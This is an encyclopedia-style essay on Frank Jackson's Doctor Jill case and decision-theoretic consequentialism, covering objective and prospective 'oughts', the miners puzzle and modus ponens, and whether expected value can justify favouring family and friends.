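# Jackson's Doctor Jill case and decision-theoretic consequentialism

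## The Doctor Jill case, its arithmetic and the miners puzzle

The Doctor Jill case is a thought experiment in moral philosophy about how to act when the relevant facts are unavailable. A doctor has to choose among three drugs, and it seems plain that she should prescribe one she knows is not the best. Frank Jackson, an Australian philosopher, presented the case in "Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection", published in the journal *Ethics* in 1991. Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends on the value of its outcomes. In its classic form, the right act is the one whose actual outcome would be best. Jackson thought the case refuted this form. He replaced actual value with expected value, then used the revised theory to respond to the charge that consequentialists cannot let people favour their family and friends.

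### The case

*Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* (Spelman 2017) reproduces Jackson's text. Jill, a physician who has read the literature carefully, can give John drug A, B or C for "a minor but not trivial skin complaint". Drug A will very probably ease the complaint but will not cure it completely. One of the other two drugs would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Spelman thinks it obvious that she should prescribe A, since B and C each carry an even chance of killing John, and few in the debate disagree.

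Later authors tend to change the details of the case, which can cause confusion. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, gives John a "nasty disease" instead of a skin complaint. In his version, B is the safe drug and A and C are the gamble. The safe drug is certain to cure John, though with uncomfortable side effects. Jackson's safe drug, A, is only very likely to work, and even then it leaves part of the complaint behind. The verdict is the same in both versions, but the mild complaint in Jackson's makes it easier to reach because Jill has so little to gain by gambling.

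### Three senses of "ought"

Suppose that B is in fact the cure. Then in one sense Jill ought to prescribe B. Spelman imagines a better-informed colleague telling her afterwards which drug was which, and Jill replying that she should have prescribed B. Jill is using the objective ought here, which is what an agent ought to do given all the facts, known or not. The subjective ought depends instead on what the agent believes, and the prospective ought on the evidence available to her. Jill's beliefs match her evidence, so in both of these senses she ought to prescribe A.

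In a variant of the case, what Jill ought to do differs in the objective, prospective and subjective senses. B is still the cure, but the published trials point strongly, and misleadingly, to C. Jill has skimmed them and thinks the odds are even. Objectively she ought to prescribe B, prospectively C, and subjectively A. Objectivism holds that moral obligation depends on the facts, subjectivism that it depends on the agent's beliefs, and prospectivism that it depends on her evidence. The arithmetic below does not settle which of these views is right.

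### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's value times its probability given the act. In symbols, if the outcomes of act *a* are O₁, O₂ and so on,

EV(*a*) = V(O₁) × Pr(O₁ | *a*) + V(O₂) × Pr(O₂ | *a*) + …

Feldman warns that the term "expected value" is a little misleading. An act's expected value is not the amount of value anyone expects from it, and may be an amount the act cannot produce. He assigns values to the outcomes in the case, which he says are arbitrary: +100 for a complete cure, +75 for the safe drug's result, −100 for death and −50 for no treatment. With Jackson's letters restored, Jill's options are as follows.

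| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe A | +75 | +75 | 75 |
| Prescribe B | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Prescribe C | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Prescribe nothing | −50 | −50 | −50 |

In the table, as in Feldman's version, the safe drug is certain to work. Jackson's drug A might fail, but if failure leaves John as badly off as no treatment would, A is still better than the gamble as long as its chance of working is above 40%.

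If *p* is Jill's probability that B is the cure, prescribing B has an expected value of 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100. This exceeds 75, the value of prescribing A, only when *p* is above 0.875, so a doctor who thought B five times as likely as C to be the cure should still prescribe A. A value of −100 is very mild for death, since it makes killing John exactly as bad as clearing up his skin is good. If death is valued at −10,000 instead, the threshold rises to about 0.9975, or odds of roughly 400 to 1.

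The rule "do whatever is most likely to be best" cannot replace maximising expected value. At 80% confidence in B, the rule favours B, but B's expected value is 60 and A's is 75. The right choice depends on how much better some outcomes are than others, not just on their ranking. If the bad drug would merely leave John with a lingering rash worth +60, the ranking (cure, partial cure, bad drug) would be the same, but at even odds the gamble would be worth 80 and Jill should take it. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, make the same point with a blind intersection on a country road. A driver should not speed through it even if there is very probably no car coming. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, speeding through could be right, even with the same odds and the same ranking of outcomes.

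The same figures also give the value of information. Suppose a free and harmless test would identify the cure. Jill would run it, prescribe the right drug and secure 100 instead of 75, so the test is worth 25 units to her. It is worth the same 25 if death counts as −10,000, because without the test she would still prescribe the safe drug. If only the facts matter, the test adds nothing, since B is the best drug whether or not she runs it.

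### Ignorance without error

Philosophers had long discussed agents who do harm while acting sensibly. Spelman describes a doctor who has strong evidence that a drug will cure her patient and, at worst, do no harm, but the drug kills him. The doctor tried to bring about the best outcome and failed because her belief was false. While she was deciding, she had no reason to distinguish between the best drug and the drug that her evidence favoured.

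Jill's evidence is incomplete, but unlike the misled doctor's, it does not mislead her, and she has no false belief about the drugs. She also knows, before she writes the prescription, that A is not the best drug, so she cannot describe her choice as an attempt to do what is objectively best. Objectivists therefore cannot defend her in a way that they can defend the misled doctor. G. E. Moore, a classic objectivist, held that we may be justified in asserting something that turns out to be false, provided it was probable enough. The misled doctor can use this defence, since it was probable that her drug was the best one, but Jill cannot, because the probability that A is the best drug is zero for her. Kolodny and MacFarlane press this objection against Moore, using an example about miners.

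### The miners

Ten men are trapped in one of two mine shafts, A or B, and the water is rising. The rescuers do not know which shaft the men are in and have enough sandbags to block only one. If they block one shaft, all the water goes into the other and drowns anyone there. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest man dies.

| | Men in A | Men in B | Expected number saved at even odds |
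|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The miners puzzle has the same structure as Jill's case, with outcomes measured in lives. Blocking neither shaft corresponds to drug A, which is certain to give a result slightly below the best, and blocking one shaft or the other corresponds to drugs B and C. The rescuers should gamble on a shaft only if they are more than 90% sure that the men are in it. They also know that blocking neither is not the best thing they could do. A preference for omissions over acts might explain the verdict on the rescuers, whose safe course is to do nothing, but it would not explain the equally firm verdict on Jill, whose safe course is to prescribe a drug. Kolodny and MacFarlane add that the verdict on the miners does not depend on consequentialism, since most reasonable theories of duty or virtue would agree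 with it.

Kolodny and MacFarlane trace the structure to a note in Donald Regan's book *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980), which predates Jackson's paper. In Regan's case, an agent called Whiff must choose whether to push a button, and another agent, Poof, faces the same choice. The result is worth 10 units if their choices match and nothing otherwise. Whiff can also override the arrangement for a guaranteed 9 units. If Poof is equally likely to push or not, Whiff should override, although either pushing or not pushing would certainly have been better.

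Derek Parfit introduced the miners in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unpublished draft that cites Regan's page and has rescuers choosing among three floodgates. He used the example to separate two kinds of rightness. An act is objectively right if it is what the agent ought to do knowing all the morally relevant facts, and "subjectively" right if it is what he ought to do given what he has reason to believe. The second is the prospective ought under another name. Parfit wrote that we ought to close the third gate even though doing so is certain to be objectively wrong, and that it is therefore too simple to say we should do whatever is most likely to be objectively right. He returned to the example in *On What Matters* (2011), with a hundred miners, ninety of whom can be saved for certain. Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit’s Conception of Normativity*, sets out that book's distinction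 between fact-relative, evidence-relative and belief-relative "ought", which match the objective, prospective and subjective oughts respectively.

Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’*, find a second oddity in the example. It is already familiar that an agent may be subjectively required to do what she knows to be objectively wrong. They argue that she may also know that she objectively ought to do something, yet not be subjectively required to do it. The argument assumes that "ought" carries over from an act to whatever the act entails, so that someone who ought to go to Paris ought to go to France. If Jill objectively ought to prescribe B, then she objectively ought to prescribe one of B and C, and the same follows if she objectively ought to prescribe C. So she knows that she objectively ought to prescribe one of the two, but she plainly should not act on that knowledge.

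Muñoz and Spencer give up the hope and keep the principle about entailment. Jackson himself, writing with Robert Pargetter, gave a well-known counterexample to that principle. Professor Procrastinate ought to accept an invitation to review a book and write the review, but perhaps he ought not to accept, because if he did, he would never write it. Similarly, if Jill would in fact choose the fatal drug, it is odd to insist that she ought to prescribe one of the pair. Muñoz and Spencer answer that the objective ought concerns what someone with full knowledge would do, and that such a person would pick the right drug. This fairly describes how they use the term, but a critic who cares about what would actually happen to John need not accept it.

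### "If" and "ought"

Much of the example's later fame comes from a puzzle about logic that Kolodny and MacFarlane drew from it. The first four claims below each look true, and together they seem to entail the fifth.

1. We ought to leave both shafts open.
2. If the men are in A, we ought to block A.
3. If the men are in B, we ought to block B.
4. The men are in A or in B.
5. So we ought to block A, or we ought to block B.

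The conclusion contradicts the opening claim. The reasoning uses little more than modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", applied once for each shaft. A shorter argument is even stranger. We ought to block neither shaft, so it is not true that we ought to block A. But if the men are in A, we ought to block it. Therefore, they are not in A. By the same steps, Jill could establish that drug B is not the cure just by reflecting on her duties.

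Kolodny and MacFarlane consider and reject the obvious solutions. An objectivist can deny that we ought to leave both shafts open, but then "ought" is of no use to the rescuers. Subjectivism, their name for the view that "ought" depends on what the agent knows, makes at least one of the two conditionals false. They consider that a drawback, and they think subjectivism also fails to make sense of advice. An adviser who knows that the men are in A might tell the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." She seems to be disagreeing with them, and she is not making a claim about what their information supports.

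The proposal that "ought" is ambiguous, objective in the conditionals and information-bound in the opening claim, faces two problems. First, the adviser's "No" would be out of place, since the two speakers would be using the word in different senses and so would not be disagreeing. Second, two senses are too few. Another adviser might be just as ignorant of where the men are but know more about how the water will flow, and so know that blocking A is what guarantees nine survivors. Her "ought" fits neither the full facts nor the rescuers' evidence. More such advisers would require more senses, which Jackson had called an "annoying profusion of oughts".

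A logician's remedy is to move "ought" to the front, so that the conditional reads "it ought to be that, if the men are in A, we block A". This stops the original argument but not a strengthened one. On the standard treatment, what ought to be is what happens in all the ideal possibilities, and every ideal possibility might, for all we know, be actual. The men must be in A or B, so we block one shaft or the other in every ideal possibility, and therefore we ought to block a shaft.

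They conclude that the only remaining option is to reject modus ponens for the ordinary English "if". They evaluate an "ought" sentence against a body of information, modelled as the set of possibilities that the information leaves open. An "if" clause temporarily shrinks this set. To assess "if the men are in A, we ought to block A", we discard the possibilities in which the men are in B and ask what we ought to do given the rest. We ought to block A, so the conditional is true. But the mere fact that the men are in A does not shrink anyone's set of possibilities. The "if" clause and the whole conditional can therefore both be true while "we ought to block A" remains false for the people who have to decide. For this to work, the ranking of possibilities must also change with the information, so that leaving both shafts open ranks above blocking A for people who don't know where the men are,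 but below it for people who know the men are in A.

Giving up modus ponens is less drastic than it sounds, because the rule still never leads from known premises to a false conclusion, a property Kolodny and MacFarlane call quasi-validity. If Jill learns that B is the cure, she may conclude that she ought to prescribe it. The rule is also safe, with minor restrictions, where the conclusion does not depend on information. Suppose the men have a jackhammer if they are in A and a blowtorch if they are in B. It follows that they have one or the other. The rule can fail when someone merely supposes that the men are in A and draws a conclusion about what we ought to do. An older counterexample by Vann McGee gives some independent support for giving up the rule. Before the American election of 1980, it was true that if a Republican won, then if it was not Reagan it would be Anderson, the other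 Republican in the race. A Republican did win, but it was not true that if Reagan failed to win, Anderson would, because Carter was far ahead of Anderson.

Other philosophers of language accept much of this picture but keep modus ponens. Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, argues that the miners paradox can be solved without rejecting it. Charlow, in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, reports a fairly broad consensus that the right notion of logical consequence avoids the challenge, but then offers a new counterexample. The consensus relies on defining a valid argument as one whose conclusion holds whenever its premises are known. Modus ponens is then valid, and the mistake is to reason from a bare supposition as though it were knowledge. To that extent, the dispute is over what to call "valid". It continues in Caso's *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026),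 which returns to both the dependence of "ought" on information and the failure of modus ponens.

Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, thinks that the puzzle does not arise. The opening claim concerns what we ought to do all things considered, and the conditionals conflict with it only if they use "ought" in the same sense. He argues that they are false in that sense. If the men are in A and we block A on a guess, all ten survive, but we have exposed them to an irresponsible risk and ought not to have done it. Bystanders would also rightly blame us, which supports the same verdict if people deserve blame only for what they ought not to have done. He thinks the conditionals sound true because we hear them as claims about what would be best. If the men are in A, our blocking A would be the best thing to happen, but a duty to block A follows only if we already accept that we ought always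 to do what is best, and the miners case is itself evidence against that principle.

This reply is simple and applies directly to Jill. If B is the cure, prescribing B would be best, but she still ought to prescribe A. Andrić does not address the argument from advice, however, and he grants that Kolodny and MacFarlane have other reasons for their view of modus ponens. His weakest point may be his claim about hindsight. He contrasts the rescuers with Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, and judged that he had acted wrongly when he learned the truth. Andrić holds that the rescuers would stand by their decision even after learning where the men had been. But when Spelman's Jill is told that B was the cure, she naturally says that she should have prescribed it. She may mean only that it would have been better if she had. But her words are about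 what she should have done, so a reader who takes them as literally true will want an objective "ought" for actions as well as for outcomes.

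## Jackson's decision-theoretic consequentialism and favouring family and friends

Decision theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, represents an agent's beliefs by the probabilities she assigns to outcomes and her desires by a ranking of outcomes according to how much she wants them. Jackson kept the agent's probabilities but replaced her ranking with consequentialism's ranking of outcomes. According to decision-theoretic consequentialism, an agent ought to maximise expected moral value, given the probabilities she assigns at the time of action. Consequentialism's ranking is impartial, so a given benefit counts the same whoever receives it.

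Two altered versions of the case show how the theory treats Jill's preferences and her beliefs. If she dislikes John and would be glad to see him dead, she should still prescribe A, because her preferences make no difference. If she instead becomes 95% confident that C is the cure, then on the values used earlier she should prescribe C, even if her confidence is baseless and C is the fatal drug. Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, reports that Jackson's probabilities reflect what the agent actually believes, not what she ought to believe. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, cites Jackson for a slightly different standard, the rationally expected consequences of an act, because it challenges agents to form their beliefs carefully. The two standards can give different verdicts for agents like the overconfident Jill.

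Heydari Fard also takes Jackson to hold that an act is right if it either has the best outcome or comes from the right motive. Jackson cannot think that having the best outcome is enough, because, as Feldman reports, he thought we would be horrified if Jill gambled, even if the gamble happened to turn out well. He doesn't require a good motive either. In a footnote that Heydari Fard quotes, he allows that someone can do the right thing for the wrong reason. A doctor who prescribes A only because its manufacturer pays her has still done what she ought to do.

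Jackson agreed with Thomas Nagel that morality requires certain motives as well as certain conduct, and he thought that a person's desires should match the consequentialist ranking. He did not think people should also desire to maximise expected value, since adding that to the ranking would be "double counting". Jill should simply want John to be well, and she does not have to calculate. Jackson thought that we sometimes ought to act without going through any mental process, because spontaneous action still draws on our beliefs, even though we do not stop to review them.

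### A guide to action

Jackson's main reason for the theory is that when we act, we can use only what is available to us at the time, not what we may learn later or what an all-knowing being would know. An agent may have no idea which act would have the best results, so the fact that an act would have them cannot by itself guide her. Jackson wrote that a guide to action "must in some appropriate sense be present to the agent's ...".

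He pressed the point with a dilemma that draws on Bernard Williams, a prominent critic of utilitarianism. If consequentialism concerns only what would in fact happen, it makes no difference to how anyone decides. If it prescribes a way of thinking, that way of thinking may have bad consequences. Jackson replied that an agent who knows her way of thinking is harmful will assign it a low expected value, and so ought not to think that way. But this only helps an agent who has noticed the harm. On Jackson's theory, someone whose constant calculating does damage she doesn't know about ought to go on calculating.

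Feldman doubts that a moral theory has to be usable, but he argues that if it does, expected value is even harder to use than actual value. To find the act with the highest actual value, an agent has to know her alternatives, all their consequences until the end of time, and the value of those consequences. To find the act with the highest expected value, she has to know every *possible* outcome of every alternative, along with its value and probability. She then has to multiply each value by its probability, add up the results for each alternative, and compare the totals.

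A real Jill could not complete even the first step. Feldman found a website listing at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States. With different doses and combinations, Jill has well over a million options, not counting over-the-counter remedies or prayers. Each option has at least thousands of possible outcomes, because Feldman counts each complete way the world might go as an outcome. In one of them, John's upset stomach clears up overnight, he feels affectionate towards his wife, and they conceive a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Jill has no number for the value of that outcome or for its probability. Asking only for her own opinions does not help, since she has never considered the matter and has none. Feldman says that if she seriously tried to do the sums, her patient would be dead before she finished.

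This last point is especially awkward for Jackson. If the probabilities have to be the agent's own and she has none for most outcomes, then expected moral value is undefined, not just hard to calculate. Jackson can answer that the probability function idealises her actual beliefs, which are vaguer. But the more he idealises them, the less sure we can be that the result is present to her mind.

J. J. C. Smart, a leading utilitarian, argued that we manage with rough estimates of likelihood when we look after our own interests, so we can do the same in ethics, and toss a coin when even rough estimates fail. Feldman replies that if guessing is good enough, defenders of actual value can guess which act would in fact be best, so the move to expected value gains nothing.

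This reply does not account for Jill's knowledge that A is not the best drug. Given that knowledge, no rough estimate of actual value will lead her to choose A, but a rough estimate of expected value will do so immediately. The future tyrant is also less of a problem for expected value. Jill has no reason to think that one drug is more likely than another to lead to his birth, so she can reasonably treat the possibility as making no difference to the comparison. She cannot ignore that possibility when comparing actual values, since one drug may really lead to his birth and another not.

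Elizabeth Harman suggested to Feldman that we might be good at intuiting which option has the highest expected value without working it out from all the particulars. Feldman thought only a mathematical savant could do this. That would probably be true if Jill had to survey a thousand outcomes for each of a million options, but an ordinary doctor can easily compare three drugs when one of them may kill the patient.

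Consequentialists also commonly reply that a criterion of rightness need not be a procedure for making decisions. Pettit traces this reply through Henry Sidgwick, who denied that we must always consciously aim at the end that makes acts right, and John Austin, who said that no sound utilitarian expected a lover to kiss his mistress "with an eye to a common weal". If Jill can follow good medical practice without calculating, Feldman's millions of options do not matter. But objectivists can give the same reply. Peter Railton, whose objective consequentialism Jackson was attacking, held that actual outcomes settle which act is right and that experience shows which ways of deciding work. Jackson therefore cannot rely on the reply alone. He also has to claim that Jill has everything she needs to work out what she ought to do. She can work out the expected value of three drugs, but not their actual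 value. Feldman mocks a similar claim by Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies, saying that one might as well claim that anyone can carve a statue like Michelangelo's *David* because chisels and marble are easy to find.

### Blame

Some philosophers use expected value only to judge whether an agent is blameless. They say that she is blameless exactly when her act has the highest expected value on her evidence. Feldman gives counterexamples in both directions. In one, a doctor who has been drinking keeps getting his sums wrong, gives up and hands over the first free sample in the drawer. By luck, this act has the highest expected value, but he is not blameless. In the other, a doctor looks everything up and checks his figures twice, but a burst of solar radiation corrupts his calculator, and he prescribes a treatment that does not have the highest expected value. He is still blameless.

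Requiring only that the agent *believes* her act has the highest expected value does not help. A young man who follows his rabbi's advice on a minor religious question may never have heard of expected value, but no one should blame him. A careless man who knows he is bad at such calculations and ignores several wise advisers may sincerely believe that his reckless choice has the highest expected value, but he deserves blame even if he happens to be right.

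The drunk doctor does not threaten Jackson's view, because he allows that people can do the right thing for bad reasons. The doctor with the faulty calculator is more troublesome. Heydari Fard thinks that Jackson's argument makes sense only if wrong acts and blameworthy acts are the same, but this doctor acts wrongly by Jackson's standard without deserving blame. Jackson would do better to distinguish wrongness from blameworthiness and base his argument on how a moral theory guides action. Feldman advises people who want to avoid blame to consult experts, follow convention or toss a coin, depending on the circumstances. He recommends calculation for some unusual medical cases, where there are few options and the doctor can look up the success rates. Jill's case, as Jackson describes it, resembles these cases.

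### Nearest and dearest

The nearest and dearest objection is that consequentialism cannot allow people to give family and friends a special place in their lives. It differs from the complaint that consequentialism demands too much, since a theory could require little sacrifice and still direct it to the wrong people. William Godwin accepted the implication in 1793, though most people find it appalling. If he could save only one person from a fire, he would choose Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings would benefit thousands, over a chambermaid, even if she were his wife or mother.

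Jackson tried to show that a consequentialist can live a recognisably normal life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) summarises his answer, it is more efficient for a dedicated consequentialist to concentrate on a small group of particular people than to promote the welfare of humanity at large, and doing so will involve forming close relationships. Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, traces an argument from our limited knowledge of other people's affairs to Mill and Sidgwick, and names Jackson as its recent defender.

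1. An agent ought to do what has the highest expected moral value, given her own probabilities.
2. She knows much better what will help the people close to her than what will help strangers.
3. Her efforts achieve more if she concentrates them on a few people than if she spreads them thinly.
4. So a life focused on family and friends will usually have the highest expected moral value open to her.

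A variant of Jill's case shows how the first two premises work together. Suppose that she has time for only one patient, and that her brother has the same complaint as John. She knows her brother's medical history well enough to tell which drug would cure him. If she treats him, he gains 100 and John, untreated, is at −50, for a total of 50. If she treats John, she has to use the safe drug, and the total is 75 − 50, or 25. She should treat her brother, even though she gives both men's interests equal weight. If only actual outcomes mattered, she would have no reason to prefer him, because one of her drugs would also cure John completely. She should prefer her brother because she doesn't know which drug that is, so Jackson needs expected value for his answer about family and friends as well as for the original case.

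### Whether the premises hold

The second premise is plausible for many everyday kinds of help. A parent knows what frightens her child, and a friend knows when to call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* adds that people often suffer more when those close to them let them down than when strangers do. But knowledge affects only how likely help is to work, and need affects how much good it does if it works. Knowing someone well might double the chance that a gift will do some good, but giving to a stranger would still do more expected good if the stranger would gain twenty times as much.

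Mulgan's main example relies on this gap. Affluent, a prosperous citizen of a rich country who already gives generously to charity, can afford either music lessons for her children or another donation. She loves her children and buys the lessons, though she knows the money would have done far more good as a donation. Mulgan thinks it fairly obvious that the best aid agencies can do more good with our money than we can by spending it in our own privileged circles. Affluent does not need to know the recipients, because the agency's staff know what they need. The argument from ignorance may have been stronger when Sidgwick made it, before donors could rely on such agencies.

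The third premise is more convincing for time and affection than for money. No one can be a close friend to a thousand people, but a donor can divide a cheque among a thousand people without knowing any of them. Even where concentrating on a few people does more good, they need not be one's own family. A nurse could devote herself to one ward, or an aid worker to one village. Jackson has to rely on the second premise, or on the affections people already have, to get from "a few people" to "my family and friends". Sidgwick relied on affection, because he thought that if we stifled our natural attachments, we would have little left to hold selfishness in check and little from which a wider benevolence could grow.

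Brian Weatherson (2003), in *Consequentialisms*, calls Jackson's claims about the moral efficiency of everyone looking after their own "bold", and discusses a case that Jamie Dreier put to him about a different theory. A hundred parents are on a beach and their hundred children need rescuing from the water. If each parent goes for their own child, 98 children survive, compared with 99 if each goes for the child in most danger. Under Jackson's theory, parents who knew this and could count on one another should go for the children in most danger. Parents who did not know it might reasonably swim to their own, so the theory allows favouritism in this case only while parents are ignorant of these outcomes.

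Robert Goodin, whose view *The Special Obligations Objection* cites alongside Jackson's, makes a better case for dividing the work. He treats special obligations as general duties that society shares out. All children need care, and they get more of it if particular adults are responsible for each of them than if everyone interferes in everyone else's family. This explains why a parent should usually attend to her own child first. It also limits the favouritism, because orphans and refugees have no one assigned to them, so everyone is responsible for helping them.

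### Bloggs and the stranger

In *Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection* (2010), Michael Smith describes a case without any of these practical considerations. Bloggs can give $100 to either his child or a stranger. He believes that the stranger would buy something slightly more beneficial, and that the consequences would otherwise be identical. He gives the money to his child. His choice shows, unsurprisingly, that he cares more about his child than about strangers.

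Jackson's theory implies that Bloggs ought to have given the money to the stranger. Bloggs knows everything that matters to the choice, and $100 has the same effect whether or not he has spent years concentrating on one person. Jackson could say that such cases are rare, since we seldom know a stranger's prospects so precisely. But Affluent faces a similar choice whenever a charity writes to her, and in her case the difference in benefit is large.

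So the answer justifies partial behaviour where the facts favour it, but not partiality itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consequentialists secure only "derivatively special" obligations, which come from a general duty to do as much good as possible. Without the practical advantages of helping his own child, the fact that the child is his would give Bloggs no reason to favour the child. Adding that parents' caring for their own children is good in itself would not help, because if Bloggs could bring about more of that good by helping another parent care for her child, he would have to do that instead.

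Jackson's view of motives makes this harder for him. If our desires should match an impartial ranking, then Bloggs is at fault for wanting his child's good more than the stranger's, as well as for acting on that desire. Railton can be more lenient, because he argues that a consequentialist has reason to cultivate loving dispositions, which do more good over a lifetime even if they sometimes lead to a less than optimal act. Parfit called such an act "blameless wrongdoing". His example is Clare, who benefits her child instead of giving a stranger a much greater benefit, and acts from motives that it is best for her to have. This view allows real love but counts many of its ordinary expressions as wrong. Mulgan doubts that it excuses Affluent, who could have foreseen that more impartial motives would do more good.

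Heydari Fard raises a related difficulty about acquiring the right desires. Her example is Jalisa, a nurse who has hardened herself to other people's pain to do her job well, and who then hurts her new partner by responding to his pain in the same way. The change in her desires served the general good at work but made her a worse partner. Heydari Fard concludes that Jackson's theory can lead people to develop desires that are then wrong by its own standards. The case suggests that one set of desires may not suit both nursing and a relationship, though it does not show that the theory picks out the wrong acts.

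Pettit argues that when someone acts out of loving care, the love they give is one of the consequences of the act and should count alongside its other effects. If so, Bloggs's gift may be worth more than what his child buys with it, and a slightly larger benefit to the stranger might not outweigh it. Smith's stipulation rules this out if "consequences" already includes the love. In any case, the extra value is finite, so it would do more to justify Bloggs's choice than Affluent's.

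Some consequentialists think partiality has no deeper justification. *The Special Obligations Objection* supports this view with Parfit's Parent's Dilemma. Two parents who cannot communicate can each either give their own child a slight benefit or help the other parent give the other child a larger one. Whatever the other parent does, each does better for their own child by choosing the slight benefit. But if both choose it, both children are worse off than if the parents had helped each other. A morality that requires each parent to put their own child first therefore defeats its own aims when everyone follows it. Defenders of such a morality can make an exception for cases where cooperation would benefit everyone's children, but utilitarians can explain that exception more easily.

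Smith thinks that the nearest and dearest objection is best understood as a similar charge, that consequentialism is, in Parfit's terms, "indirectly collectively self-defeating". If enough of us tried to maximise impartial value, we would give up the projects that make our lives worth living, and we would all be worse off. On this reading, Bloggs's giving the money to the stranger is troubling because of what would happen to us if we all lived that way.

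In *Replies to My Critics*, Jackson answered the contributors to the volume that included Smith's chapter, mostly leaving aside points he agreed with. His 1991 theory suggests one response to Smith. An agent who expects that constant impartial effort will ruin her life, and make her less useful to others, should assign that effort a low expected value and keep her friends. But Smith's worry is about what many people do together, and Jackson's theory applies to one agent at a time. Affluent may rightly believe that her children would lose little without music lessons and that her cheque will not change what anyone else does. She then ought to send it, and so should every parent in her position, each time the choice comes up. The need would shrink as more people gave, so they might stop before their lives were ruined, but how soon depends on how great the need is and how many others give.

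## What Jill ought to do: answers from facts, beliefs and evidence

Jackson's argument for expected value relies on the verdict that Jill should prescribe A, and so does his answer about family and friends. Philosophers disagree about whether that verdict shows what she is morally obligated to do, and therefore about whether it refutes objective consequentialism.

Jackson did not set out his argument step by step. Spelman reconstructs it as follows.

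1. Jill should prescribe A.
2. If Jill should prescribe A, then she is morally obligated to prescribe A.
3. So she is morally obligated to prescribe A.
4. If objective consequentialism is true, she is not morally obligated to prescribe A.
5. So objective consequentialism is false.

The fourth claim holds because A is not the drug with the best actual outcome. The argument would also count against any other theory on which actual consequences help determine which acts are right. Most critics accept that Jill should prescribe A, at least in some sense, but dispute the inference from "should" to "morally obligated".

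### Two senses of "should", or many

When Jill says afterwards that she should have prescribed B, she need not take back her earlier judgement that she should prescribe A. Jurors who convict a man on strong evidence, and later learn that someone framed him, can likewise say that they should not have convicted him. If both of Jill's judgements are true, "should" seems to have two senses, and perhaps only one of them implies an obligation. Dorsey, in *Objective Morality, Subjective Morality and the Explanatory Question*, accepts both an objective and a subjective morality and treats the objective one as fundamental. An objective consequentialist who agrees can say that the verdict that Jill should prescribe A belongs to subjective morality and does not affect the fundamental theory.

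Jackson thought that two senses would not be enough. His "annoying profusion of 'oughts'" includes what Jill ought to do given her own beliefs, given what she learns later, given what some onlooker knows and given what God knows. He saw no alternative to accepting them all. But a single meaning may be enough. Risberg, in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, suggests that "ought" has one meaning with a gap for a body of information, which the context fills. Similarly, an act can be legal in France and illegal in Spain without "legal" having a separate meaning for each country.

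This reduces the number of meanings, but the answers still conflict. Risberg quotes a dialogue by Michael Zimmerman in which a well-informed adviser tells Jill that she objectively ought to prescribe one drug, subjectively another and prospectively the third. Jill accuses the adviser of prevaricating and asks which "ought" really counts. Jackson said he meant the "ought" that is "most immediately relevant to action", but an objectivist could reply that nothing is more relevant to Jill's action than which drug will cure John.

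Spelman tries to avoid the problem by asking about moral obligation instead of what Jill "should" do. He rejects the second premise because we often should do things that we have no moral obligation to do, such as giving more to charity than morality demands or keeping our elbows off the table. Objectivism implies that Jill violated a moral obligation by prescribing A, but he thinks she obviously would not say so on learning that B was the cure. He also describes Amanda, who sees smoke in a hotel and pulls the fire alarm, unaware that an evildoer has wired it to a bomb. The bomb kills several people, though the fire would have killed nobody. Spelman thinks that in one sense Amanda should not have pulled the alarm, but that she would not say she had violated an obligation.

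This argument is better than the original because it does not depend on an ambiguous word. Its weakness is that "you violated a moral obligation" sounds like an accusation, so Jill may reject the description only because she is not to blame. Spelman thinks that nobody can violate a moral obligation without being to blame. He argues that anyone who violates one deserves some punishment, if only the reproaches of her own conscience, and that Jill does not deserve even that. Objectivists since Moore have denied that wrongdoing implies blame. They can point out that if I leave a party with your jacket because it looks exactly like mine, I seem to have wronged you, though nobody should blame me.

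### Keeping objectivism

The jacket is one of Peter Graham's examples. His *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* gives a qualified defence of objectivism and rejects the idea that the two sides use "wrong" in different senses. On his view, a morally conscientious person, someone especially concerned to avoid wrongdoing, is asking a single question when she asks herself what it would be wrong to do. Objectivists and their opponents disagree about which facts answer it.

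Graham accepts some surprising implications of objectivism. In one example, Chen can help Gomez look for a wallet by switching on a light. All her evidence indicates that this is harmless, but someone has connected the switch to a bomb that will kill twenty people. According to objectivism, Chen acts wrongly if she flips the switch. She would nevertheless deserve blame for *not* flipping it, because as far as she knows, she could help without harming or burdening anyone.

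He also agrees that a conscientious doctor in Jill's position would prescribe A. According to Spelman, he regards the "should" in "Jill should prescribe A" as pragmatic, with no implications for her moral obligations. He explains her choice by saying that some wrongs are worse than others, and a person who cares about avoiding them will commit a minor wrong for certain rather than risk a grave one. If we measure the wrongness of a prescription by how far its result falls short of the best available, then on the values used earlier, prescribing A has a wrongness of 25. Prescribing B has a wrongness of 0 if it is the cure and 200 if it is the killer, which averages 100 at even odds. A doctor who minimises expected wrongness will therefore prescribe A, and on this measure she will always choose the same drug as a doctor who maximises expected value.

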